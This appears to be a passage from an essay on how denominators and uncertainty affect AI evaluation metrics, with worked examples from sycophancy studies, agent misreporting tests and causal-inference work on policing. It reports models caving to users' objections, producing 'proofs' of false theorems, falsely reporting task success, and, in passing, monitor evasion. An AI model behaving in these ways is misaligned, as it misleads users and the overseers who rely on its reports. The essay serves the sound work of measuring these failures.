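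Anthropic reports results for hacking skill with safeguards off and on. In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source software from a description of the weakness. Sonnet 5 succeeded in 52.7% of the 1,507 tasks without safeguards and in none of the same tasks with the default ones. The first rate estimates what an attacker could do after getting round the safeguards, and the second what they could do with the safeguards in place. A security team trying to reproduce a flaw in its own software would count the second result as a complete failure, unless Anthropic had exempted the team from the safeguards.

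## How often do models give in to a user who disagrees, and from which answers?

Changing an answer, like refusing a request, can be right or wrong. In the standard test for sycophancy, the user objects to each of the model's answers and the evaluator counts how many the model changes. The evaluator can then calculate the share changed among all the answers, among those that were initially right, or among those that were initially wrong.

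In an invented example, models P and Q each answer 100 questions, and the user objects to every answer. P answers 90 questions correctly and Q answers 50 correctly.

| Invented counts | Model P | Model Q | Which changes less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers abandoned | 18 ÷ 100 = 18% | 15 ÷ 100 = 15% | Q |
| Right answers abandoned | 9 ÷ 90 = 10% | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% | P |
| Wrong answers abandoned | 9 ÷ 10 = 90% | 5 ÷ 50 = 10% | Q |

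Q has the lower overall rate, although it abandons right answers twice as often as P. The overall rate is an average of the other two, weighted by how many answers were right and wrong at first. If Q had been right on 90 questions, as P was, and those two rates had stayed the same, it would have changed 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 19% of its answers, more than P did.

The overall rate also doesn't show how the objections affect accuracy. If both models switch to the right answer whenever they abandon a wrong one, P still has 90 right answers after the objections, while Q drops from 50 to 45.

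### SycEval's pooled rate

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged three 2024 models' answers to mathematical and medical questions with objections of four strengths. The weakest only contradicted the answer. The second added a claim to expertise, the third also gave a justification, and the strongest also included a made-up citation.

The models changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.52% of the 15,345 usable replies, and a right answer to a wrong one in 14.66%. Fanous and colleagues added these together to get an overall sycophancy rate of 58.19%. Three-quarters of the changes were corrections, although the combined rate makes the models look very easy to sway.

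Google's Gemini had the highest overall rate of changed answers, 62.47%, but the lowest rate of right-to-wrong changes, 9.25%, so it was the worst or the best of the three depending on which changes count. The 9.25% is a share of all replies, including those to questions Gemini had first got wrong, so it understates how often Gemini abandoned a right answer. The paper doesn't report how many first answers were right, but its other rates give a minimum for the share abandoned. Gemini went from wrong to right in 53.22% of replies, so at most 46.78% began with a right answer, and it abandoned at least 20% of those (9.25 ÷ 46.78). The same calculation for all three models together gives at least 26%.

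Gemini may not have been the best at keeping right answers. If 30% of its challenged answers were right at first, compared with 50% for the three models together, it would have abandoned 31% of its right answers, slightly more than the 29% for the three together.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* reuses SycEval but focuses on changes from a right answer to a wrong one, because a change in the other direction is "not clearly an error". Right-to-wrong changes seem the better numerator, and the matching denominator is the number of answers that were right at first.

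The grader affects both numbers because it labels the first and second answers. When *FIGS* reran SycEval on GPT-5.6 Luna, switching graders cut the number of flagged items from 93 to 40 out of 400.

The wording of the objection also affects how often models give in. On the mathematics questions, Fanous and colleagues found more sycophancy when the objection came before the model had answered (61.75%) than afterwards (56.52%). *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the test, attributes most of that gap to whether the objection names a particular answer, not to its timing.

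### Separate rates for right and wrong answers

Some 2026 studies state their denominators clearly. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports one rate for answers that were right at first and another for answers that were wrong, after the same kinds of objection:

| | Right answers changed to wrong | Wrong answers changed to right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen model | 41.8% of 636 | 12.5% of 136 |
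| Llama model | 43.1% of 656 | 14.0% of 136 |

Objections did far more harm than good in this test. At the Qwen model's rates, they would improve its accuracy only if it initially got fewer than about 23% of the questions right. A rate pooled across right and wrong answers would be much harder to interpret, because it also depends on how many of each the test includes. It would be 37% for the Qwen model, but 33% if the researchers had included twice as many wrong answers.

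*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* counts only questions that the model can demonstrably answer correctly. It also tested objections that gave no reason and no alternative answer, which flipped 38.6% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 10.7% from Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.8% from Gemma-2-9B-it. Gemma's rate comes from only 12 flipped answers, but the denominator must be about 1,500 questions, so the rate is fairly precise.

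A model may change its answer when asked a question again, even if it knows the answer and nobody has objected. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, therefore asked eleven recent models to answer again both with and without an objection, and subtracted the rate of change without an objection from the rate with one. This correction can be large, since Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on the longer arithmetic problems when nobody had objected.

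The arithmetic problems have known answers, so Huang and Zhang could compare how objections affected right and wrong ones. When the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, while Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones.

The written replies suggest why. When the user did not object, 15% of Sonnet 4.6's replies showed new working. Under four of the six politely worded objections and opinions, 70–91% did, and most of the replies with new working ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in without redoing the sum. A single rate of changed answers would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's giving in.

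Huang and Zhang also used 240 short moral stories, in which the model judges whether the narrator did something wrong. These have no agreed right answers, so the denominator is all the stories. The ranking still depended on what the user said:

| Increase in changed verdicts, in percentage points | User states the opposite view | User mildly disputes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
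| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, the rankings for stated opinions had almost no correlation with those for disputes that named no alternative. The size of the increase also depended on which stories were tested. Sonnet 5's was 91.7 points on the ten stories where its repeated verdicts were most divided, compared with 25.5 points over all 240. An evaluator who tested only close calls would therefore report a much higher rate.

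### "Proving" false theorems

A user can also be wrong from the start. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) used a model to turn problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible false statements. One problem asks for all functions that satisfy an equation, and the altered version asks for a proof that a nonzero one exists. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad checked the statements, and 504 remained.

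A response counts as sycophantic if the model misses the flaw in a false statement and produces a "proof" of it. GPT-5 had the lowest sycophancy rate of the ten models, 29.0%. Another model graded the responses, and its labels agreed with human labels 95% of the time.

For the 321 problems that require a proof, Petrov and colleagues also checked whether each model could solve the original, true version. Five of the ten models show how this changes the ranking:

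| False statements "proved" | Original solved | Original not solved | All proof problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.5% | 47.7% | 38.9% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 34.6% | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.4% | 43.2% | 43.0% |
| Grok-4 | 41.0% | 45.6% | 44.6% |
| o4-mini | 37.1% | 62.5% | 57.6% |

GPT-5 ranks first of the ten models overall and on the problems it could solve, but fourth on the ones it couldn't. GPT-OSS-120B ranks first on its own unsolved problems and sixth on its solved ones. GPT-5 trails GPT-OSS-120B by 4.5 points on unsolved problems, a gap that could be due to chance. GPT-5's unsolved problems may also have been harder, since it solved about a third of the originals, more than GPT-OSS-120B did.

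The problems a model can solve in their original form are the better test of sycophancy. A model that can prove the true theorem can probably see that the altered one is false, while a model that can't may have missed the flaw. But a mathematician who wants to know how often a model will give a convincing "proof" of a false conjecture needs the rate for all problems, because a bad proof is just as misleading when it comes from a lack of skill.

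Differences in difficulty also make it hard to compare types of problem, because problems that need only a final answer tend to be easier than proofs. For each model, Petrov and colleagues therefore picked proof problems that it solved about as often as the final-answer ones. Most models were still more sycophantic on proofs, by as much as 22.5 points, but DeepSeek-V3.1 was 18.3 points more sycophantic on final-answer problems.

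Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the problem first cut its overall sycophancy rate by 34.1 points. Much of the improvement in this experiment came from responses that proved the correct theorem without telling the user that theirs was false. These responses count as non-sycophantic, but a user who didn't read the proof closely might still believe the false statement.

### Sycophancy in real conversations

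Real conversations rarely have a known correct answer, so companies usually have a model judge whether a reply is too agreeable. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, limited to one per user. In about 38,000 of them, users asked for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job. The grading model classified 9% of these guidance conversations as sycophantic, for example when Claude agreed that someone's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side.

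The sycophancy rate was 38% in conversations about spirituality and 25% in those about relationships. Anthropic focused its training on relationship conversations because they produced the most sycophantic cases. These conversations made up 12% of all guidance conversations, so they accounted for about 3 of the 9 sycophantic ones in every 100.

Sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of the others. Only about 16% of users pushed back, so nearly three-quarters of the sycophantic conversations contained no pushback. A test in which the user always objects would not show how those cases arise. Pushback explains little of the high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships. Users pushed back in 21% of those conversations and 15% of the rest. At the published rates, six extra percentage points of pushback would add only about half a point of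 sycophancy.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. The comparison comes from a stress test in which the models continued conversations where earlier Claude models had already been sycophantic, so it doesn't mean that the rate in ordinary use fell from 25% to 12.5%.

OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process when it launched an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o in 2025. Some expert testers had doubts, but OpenAI went ahead because users in trials responded well. It then had to withdraw the update. For GPT-5, it measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies to real users. It reported that the rate was 69% lower than the latest GPT-4o's for free users and 75% lower for paying users, but it did not give GPT-4o's rates.

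Without a starting rate, a 69% fall could mean almost anything:

| If GPT-4o's rate was | GPT-5's rate would be | Fewer sycophantic replies per million |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.2% | 138,000 |
| 1% | 0.31% | 6,900 |
| 0.01% | 0.0031% | 69 |

Paying users could still have ended up with more sycophancy than free users, even though their rate fell by a larger percentage. If the rate started at 4% for paying users and 2% for free users, it would end at 1% for paying users and 0.62% for free users.

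OpenAI also scored the models for sycophancy on a fixed set of test messages. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. These scores can't replace the missing starting rate, because OpenAI chose messages that could elicit a bad response, and because a score of 0.145 may reflect how sycophantic the replies were as well as how many were sycophantic.

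### Needless disagreement

A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on any test in which the user is always wrong. The denominator has to include cases in which the user is right to detect models that keep a wrong answer after being corrected.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) defines separate measures for abandoning a correct answer and failing to correct a wrong one. In the first case, the user objects without giving any new information. In the second, the user supplies evidence. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* likewise tests whether assistants accept correct suggestions and resist incorrect ones.

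In another invented example, V and W each face 100 objections from users who are wrong and 100 from users who are right:

| Invented counts | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in when the user is wrong | 5 ÷ 100 = 5% | 15 ÷ 100 = 15% |
| Refuses to change when the user is right | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% |

V looks three times better than W on a test that includes only mistaken users. But if both kinds of error are equally bad, V is the better model only when fewer than one objection in six is right. An expert who uses a model to check work in their own field will probably be right more often than that, so would be better off with W.

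Petrov and colleagues' results include a partial check of this kind, because they also gave the models the true versions of their problems. After they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reject false statements, the share of false statements it "proved" fell from 55.6% to 51.0%. The share of true problems it solved rose from 33.4% to 37.9%, so it had not simply learned to reject more of everything.

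Needless criticism is harder to measure in personal advice. Anthropic's 9% counts only excessive agreement, so a model that found fault with every plan could score close to zero. To calculate a rate of needless criticism, an evaluator would need conversations in which the user's plan was sound, and would have to judge whether it was sound from the user's account alone.

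## How can models be compared when each one determines its own denominator?

The share of right answers that a model abandons is measured only on questions it first got right, and its misreporting rate only on tasks it failed. Failures, attempts and non-refusals all depend on the model's behavior, so two models that take the same test end up with different denominators. A gap between their misreporting rates can therefore come from how they report failures or from which tasks they failed, and the cause can't be determined from the two rates alone.

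Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients die before an outcome is measured. Rubin's *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* gives the example of a drug trial that measures quality of life. Suppose 100 patients get the drug and 100 similar patients don't. Without the drug, 60 robust patients survive, with an average quality of life of 70 out of 100. With it, 60 robust patients survive with an average of 75, and 30 frail patients survive with an average of 40. The survivors' average is 70 without the drug and 63 with it, so the drug seems to reduce quality of life, although it helped the robust patients and kept 30 more people alive.

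Random assignment makes the two groups of patients alike at the start of the trial. But the drug affects who survives, so looking only at survivors makes the groups different again.

In 2002, Rubin and Constantine Frangakis proposed principal stratification, which sorts patients by what would happen to them under each treatment. Some would survive either way, some only with the drug, some only without it, and some in neither case. The treatment a patient gets doesn't change which group they belong to, so *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats the group as a trait the patient had before the trial. Quality of life can be compared under both treatments only for patients who would survive either way. In the example, these are the robust patients, and the drug raises their average quality of life from 70 to 75.

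Each patient gets only one treatment. So, as *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains, a randomised trial shows how many patients survive under each treatment, but not how many would survive under both. Researchers need further assumptions to estimate the drug's effect on patients who would survive under both.

### Failures that both models share

Evaluators of AI models are in a better position, because they can give both models the same task. In the invented example from the start, model A failed 40 of 200 tasks and model B failed 100. Suppose that B failed all 40 of the tasks that A failed, and 60 others:

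| False successes per failure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks that both failed | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% | 22 ÷ 40 = 55% |
| 60 tasks that only B failed | no failures | 8 ÷ 60 = 13% |
| All failures | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% | 30 ÷ 100 = 30% |

B did slightly worse than A on the tasks that both failed. It looks much better over all failures only because it rarely misreported the 60 tasks that A completed. This resembles Simpson's paradox, except that A has no misreporting rate on those 60 tasks because it failed none of them.

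The shared failures are a fairer test of how the models behave in the same situation, but they are an unusual sample. They include only tasks that the stronger model failed and leave out 60% of B's failures, so they are a poor guide to what B's users will see. They may also include a high proportion of broken tasks, since every model fails a task with a faulty answer key. If the key was wrong for 10 of the 40 tasks, and both models had solved those and truthfully said so, the corrected rates would be 10 ÷ 30 = 33% for A and 12 ÷ 30 = 40% for B.

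The shared set also changes with the models in the comparison. A could beat B, B could beat a third model, C, and C could beat A, because each pair is compared on a different set of shared failures. Using only the tasks that all three failed would prevent such a circle, but adding a fourth model could then change the order of the first three, and the set might become very small. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* raises a similar objection to principal stratification in medicine, where the group that would survive regardless of treatment may be small or empty, which makes its role in decisions unclear.

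With a single run, chance partly determines which tasks both models fail. If A had a 20% chance of failing any task and B a 50% chance, they would both fail about 20 of the 200 tasks by coincidence. A second run would also produce about 20 shared failures, but only about two would be on the same tasks as before. Running every task ten or more times would show how often each model fails it and how often the model misreports those failures. The evaluator could then compare the models task by task, weighting each task equally. Pooling all the failures instead would give the most weight to the tasks each model fails most often, and the models would again have different denominators.

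### The dispute over police records

Researchers who study racial bias in policing often have records only of the people officers stopped. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) pointed out in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that if officers stop people partly because of their race, the bias that researchers want to measure also affects who is in the records.

Suppose officers see 1,000 minority civilians and 1,000 white civilians. In each group, 100 are committing assault and 400 are jaywalking. Officers stop everyone committing assault and use force on 40% of them. They also stop all the minority jaywalkers and use force on 10% of them, but they stop none of the white jaywalkers.

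| Invented counts | Minority civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 500 | 100 |
| Uses of force | 40 + 40 = 80 | 40 |
| Force per stop | 16% | 40% |
| Force per encounter | 8% | 4% |

The stop records suggest that officers treat white people more harshly, although minority civilians are twice as likely to experience force. The jaywalking stops lower the rate of force per stop for minority civilians, just as B's extra failures lowered its misreporting rate.

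Knox and colleagues used principal stratification to sort encounters into those in which officers would stop anyone, only a minority civilian, only a white civilian, or nobody. They reanalysed stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013. An analysis that ignored bias in stopping would attribute 10% of uses of force against black and Hispanic civilians to discrimination, but their corrected estimate was 39%. For handcuffing, the correction raised the estimated number of discriminatory cases from 10,000 to about 56,000.

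The correction depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the stop records. One is that officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass. The researchers also needed an estimate of the share of minority stops that would not have happened if the civilian had been white. Their *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that a coding error set this share at 35% instead of 32% in some calculations for black civilians, which changed those results only slightly.

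Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, showed that even the true average effect of race among people who were stopped can point the wrong way. It can suggest bias against white people when officers are biased against minorities both in stopping them and in using force. They proposed comparing the risk of force per encounter:

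ratio of force per encounter = ratio of force per stop × over-representation in stops

Over-representation is the ratio of minority to white civilians among stops, divided by the same ratio among encounters. In the invented example, police stop five minority civilians for every white one but encounter equal numbers of each, so the over-representation is 5. The minority-to-white ratio of force per stop is 16 ÷ 40 = 0.4, and multiplying it by the over-representation gives the ratio of force per encounter, 0.4 × 5 = 2.

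In the New York data, black civilians were 1.29 times as likely as white ones to experience force once stopped. The corrected ratio was between 13.6 and 32.3, depending on the data used for encounters. No dataset records everyone an officer sees, so Zhao and colleagues used surveys of residents and of people's contact with the police, which they describe as crude approximations. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the correction much better than its size.

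Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, defended some studies that include only people who have already been selected. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads an arrest report and decides whether to press charges. The arrest may have been discriminatory, but it happened before the prosecutor learned the person's race. Researchers can therefore measure discrimination in charging among arrested people if they can account for the other differences between cases that affect the decision. Gaebler and colleagues call this condition subset ignorability. It would fail if, for example, prosecutors also used witness statements that researchers couldn't see, and those statements were more common in white people's cases.

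Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) replied in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* that the condition is implausible for police use of force. If officers stop minority civilians for jaywalking but white civilians only for assault, the two sets of stops are comparable only if officers are equally violent towards jaywalkers and people committing assault. More generally, when officers are biased in whom they stop and unrecorded factors such as suspicion affect both stops and force, the condition holds only if different biases cancel exactly.

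Each argument seems right for a different kind of case. A researcher who has the whole arrest report can see what the prosecutor saw, but a stop record leaves out much of what made an officer suspicious.

Unlike police researchers, evaluators know every task the models received, so they can calculate false successes per item without outside data.

### Changes caused by training

The same selection problem can appear when researchers compare a model before and after training. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained a model to change its writing style, mainly by giving shorter answers with fewer lists. Han tested the model before and after training on 8,139 questions about social groups that didn't contain enough information to answer. The right response was to say so, but the original model chose an answer to 18.6% of the questions.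 About 86% of those answers matched a stereotype, so it gave a stereotyped answer to 16.0% of all questions. After one training run, the model gave a stereotyped answer to 17.3% of all questions.

Han separates the increase into two parts:

change in stereotyped answers per item = old stereotyped share × change in answer rate + new answer rate × change in stereotyped share

Answering more questions accounted for 1.15 of the 1.24 percentage point increase, and a larger share of stereotyped answers accounted for the other 0.09. This breakdown correctly explains the change in the rate per item. But as Han points out, it doesn't prove that the model's preference for stereotypes stayed almost the same, because the two versions answered different questions. The trained model could have become more prone to stereotypes on the questions it already answered before training, while a lower share of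 stereotyped answers to the new questions hid the change.

### Giving every model the same failures

One remedy is to fix the denominator before the tested model acts, by giving it broken tools or ready-made transcripts of failed coding sessions. The failure then comes before the behaviour being tested, as the arrest comes before the prosecutor's decision.

This makes the comparison fair on those items, but a model might not have produced those failures itself. A model that almost never breaks a database in real work may still have to explain a broken one in the test.

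### Reweighting by difficulty

Another remedy is to calculate each model's misreporting rate at each level of difficulty and then average the rates using the same mix for both models. Suppose that 70 of the 200 tasks given to A and B were harder and 130 were easier:

| False successes per failure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks | 18 ÷ 36 = 50% | 25 ÷ 50 = 50% |
| Easier tasks | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% | 5 ÷ 50 = 10% |
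| All failures | 50% | 30% |
| Reweighted to 90% harder, 10% easier | 50% | 46% |

In the last row, B has the same mix of harder and easier failures as A, and most of the gap disappears. If A instead has B's half-and-half mix, the gap is still 20 points. But half of A's reweighted rate then depends on its four failures on easier tasks, and one more false report among those four would raise the rate by 12.5 points. If A had failed none of the easier tasks, it would have no rate on those tasks to reweight.

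Reweighting corrects only for differences that the evaluator has measured. B's reweighted rate of 46% is lower than its 55% on the shared failures, because two levels of difficulty are too few to capture all the differences between the tasks. Finer levels would help, but each would contain fewer failures.

Evaluators should also measure difficulty by something outside the comparison, such as the time people need for a task or the success rates of other models. If they define a task as hard because A failed it, A's own results affect the denominator again. They also can't assume which way the correction will go, because B misreported more of its harder failures in this example, but the agents in AppWorld misreported more of their easier ones.

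### Risk and coverage

When models abstain from some questions, evaluators can compare them at the same coverage, which is the share of questions a model answers. Selective risk is a model's wrong answers as a share of the questions it answers, and generalised risk is its wrong answers as a share of all questions.

If each answer comes with a confidence score, the evaluator can discard answers below some threshold and calculate the error rate, or risk, for the rest. Repeating this with different thresholds gives a risk-coverage curve, which shows how the error rate changes as the model answers more questions.

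In an earlier example, model C answered 120 of 200 questions and got 12.5% of those wrong, while model D answered all 200 and got 24.5% wrong. Suppose that 38 of D's 49 errors were among its 80 least confident answers. If D had abstained on those 80, it would have got 11 of the other 120 wrong, or about 9%, which is a lower error rate than C's at the same coverage. When coverage is equal, selective and generalised risk rank models in the same order, because every model has answered the same number of questions. The models may have answered different questions, however, and one model's could have been easier.

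Several 2026 studies apply this method to language models. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares models trained to abstain with methods that discard low-confidence answers. Each trained model has only one combination of risk and coverage, so the paper adjusts the confidence threshold of the other methods until their coverage matches. Otherwise, a method could appear to reduce errors just by answering fewer questions.

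*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen-7B, could judge its own answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the model answered the 80% of questions with the highest confidence scores. Its error rate on those was 36.9% when the score was the average likelihood of the answer's words, and 27.1% when the model checked its own answer. With the error rate limited to 10%, the model could answer 46.3% of the questions using self-checking, compared with 0.9% using the likelihood score. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, self-checking made less difference when the model answered 80% of the questions. It lowered the error rate from 44.4% to 39.5%, and another likelihood score did better than both, at 37.5%.

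A low selective risk means little without the coverage. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a model that always abstains has no selective risk, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. The study therefore also reports a score that combines the two:

score = coverage × (1 − selective risk − t)

Here t is the confidence a model should have before it answers, so the score works like the penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) described earlier. The ranking depends on how confident the user needs the model to be. D scores higher than C when t = 50% (0.255 to 0.225), but lower when t = 75% (0.005 to 0.075).

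### When averaging the curve changes the ranking

Researchers often summarise a whole curve by averaging the risk over all levels of coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, showed that it matters which risk they average. In this invented example, two methods each give 20 answers, ranked from most to least confident:

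| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the wrong answers | 1st | 10th, 11th and 12th |
| Average selective risk | 18% | 10% |
| Average generalised risk | 5% | 7.5% |

Method X made one mistake, in its most confident answer. If the evaluator keeps only that answer, the selective risk is 100%. It falls to 50% with two answers and 33% with three, and averages 18% across all 20 steps. The generalised risk is 1 ÷ 20 = 5% at every step, because the denominator is always all 20 questions. X therefore looks worse than Y on average selective risk, although Y made three times as many mistakes.

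Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six sets of images. Switching from average selective risk to average generalised risk changed the top three methods on five of the six sets. The rankings under each measure were stable when the researchers resampled the images, so chance doesn't explain the differences. In one comparison, a method ranked higher under average selective risk even though it was less accurate and worse at giving wrong answers low confidence. The better method ranked lower mainly because of a few of its 446 errors, which it made with high confidence on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

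They consider selective risk suitable for a system with a fixed threshold. For example, a patient whose scan the system has accepted wants to know how often accepted results are wrong. They recommend generalised risk for comparing methods across many thresholds, because it doesn't assume that the system has already accepted the answer.

These results are for image classifiers, but the arithmetic is the same for language models. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of scientific questions, summarises its curves by average selective risk, so a few confident errors could strongly affect its rankings too. It also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage, where single errors matter much less.

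Risk-coverage curves are harder to apply to agents. Agents usually report that a task is finished without giving a confidence score, and an action such as deleting a file can't be discarded afterward the way an evaluator discards an answer.

### The full outcome table

The remedies so far each produce another rate. An evaluator can also publish what both models did on every task, and let readers calculate whichever rate they need. For A and B, the results might be:

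| Number of tasks | B completed it | B admitted failure | B falsely reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A completed it | 100 | 52 | 8 |
| A admitted failure | 0 | 13 | 7 |
| A falsely reported success | 0 | 5 | 15 |

The table contains both models' totals and the results on their shared failures. It also makes comparisons more precise. A alone made a false report on 5 tasks, and B alone on 7 + 8 = 15. Both made false reports on another 15 tasks, which don't affect the difference between them.

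Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models through their differences on each question, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. B's rate per item is 5 points higher than A's. Calculated from the differences on each task, the 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in which tasks the test contained, is 0.7 to 9.3 points. A reader with only the totals would have to treat the two sets of results as independent. The interval would then be −1.5 to 11.5 points, so the reader couldn't rule out that the models were equally good.

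Neither calculation suits the rate per failure, because the two sets of failures overlap only partly. For such sets, Han's methods include repeatedly resampling the data in a way that accounts for the overlap. For A and B, this kind of calculation gives an interval of roughly 4 to 36 points around the 20-point gap. A's advantage per item and B's advantage per failure are therefore both unlikely to be due to chance.

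B's disadvantage on the shared failures is much less certain. Only B made a false report on 7 tasks and only A did on 5, a split that chance could easily produce. The interval for the 5-point gap runs from about −12 to 22 points. If the true gap were 5 points, an evaluator would need about 930 shared failures for an 80% chance of detecting it, which would take about 4,700 tasks.

A table like this works for two models but not for ten, since three outcomes for each would give 59,049 combinations. A file with one row for each task and one column for each model would be more practical. It could leave out the content of the tasks, so developers couldn't use it to train models on the test. But a full table would still contain any errors in the labels, and readers would still have to decide which rate matters to them.

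### Smaller denominators and wider intervals

Another disadvantage of the rate per failure is its smaller denominator. A's 20 false reports in 40 failures give a rate of 50%, with a 95% interval of about 35–65%. The same 20 reports in 200 tasks give 10%, with an interval of about 7–15%. The first interval is almost four times as wide in percentage points, but it is no wider relative to the rate, because both rates are based on the same 20 cases.

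As models improve, they fail fewer tasks, so the rate of misreporting per failure becomes less precise. If A's successor failed 20 of the 200 tasks and misreported 10, its rate would still be 50%, but the interval would widen to about 30–70%. Testing it on 400 tasks would bring the number of failures back to 40. Choosing harder tasks would produce more failures without adding tasks, but the failures would be of a different kind.

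These intervals assume that each case is independent. Suppose that A's 40 failures came from ten users, four from each, and that the wording of a user's requests led A to misreport either all four or none. There would then be only ten independent observations. If A misreported all four failures for five users and none for the other five, the rate would still be 50%, but the interval would be about 24–76%. A single user can have a large effect, as in the coding sessions where one person accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion.

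Test questions also come in groups, called clusters. In DROP, many questions are about the same passage, and MGSM contains the same mathematics problems translated into several languages. Miller found that allowing for clusters made the standard error, which determines the width of the interval, about three times as large on DROP and almost twice as large on MGSM. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as having one-ninth as many independent questions.

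Han's results show how this can change a conclusion. The 8,139 questions came from 264 templates, and questions from the same template share wording. All three training runs appeared to change how often the model answered when Han treated the questions as independent, but the intervals for two of the runs included zero when Han resampled whole templates. In one of those two, the answer rate rose by 0.65 points, with an interval from −0.42 to 1.86.

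*evalci* (2026), a program for comparing evaluations, does this resampling automatically, drawing whole clusters instead of single answers. Many evaluators apparently still don't allow for all the sources of uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small, which would make correct intervals 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones.

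Repeated runs of the same task also form a cluster, so ten runs on each of 40 tasks are not 400 independent tests. The repeats reduce the uncertainty from a model behaving differently each time, but not the uncertainty about whether those 40 tasks are typical. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, so after a few runs the evaluator would do better to add new tasks.
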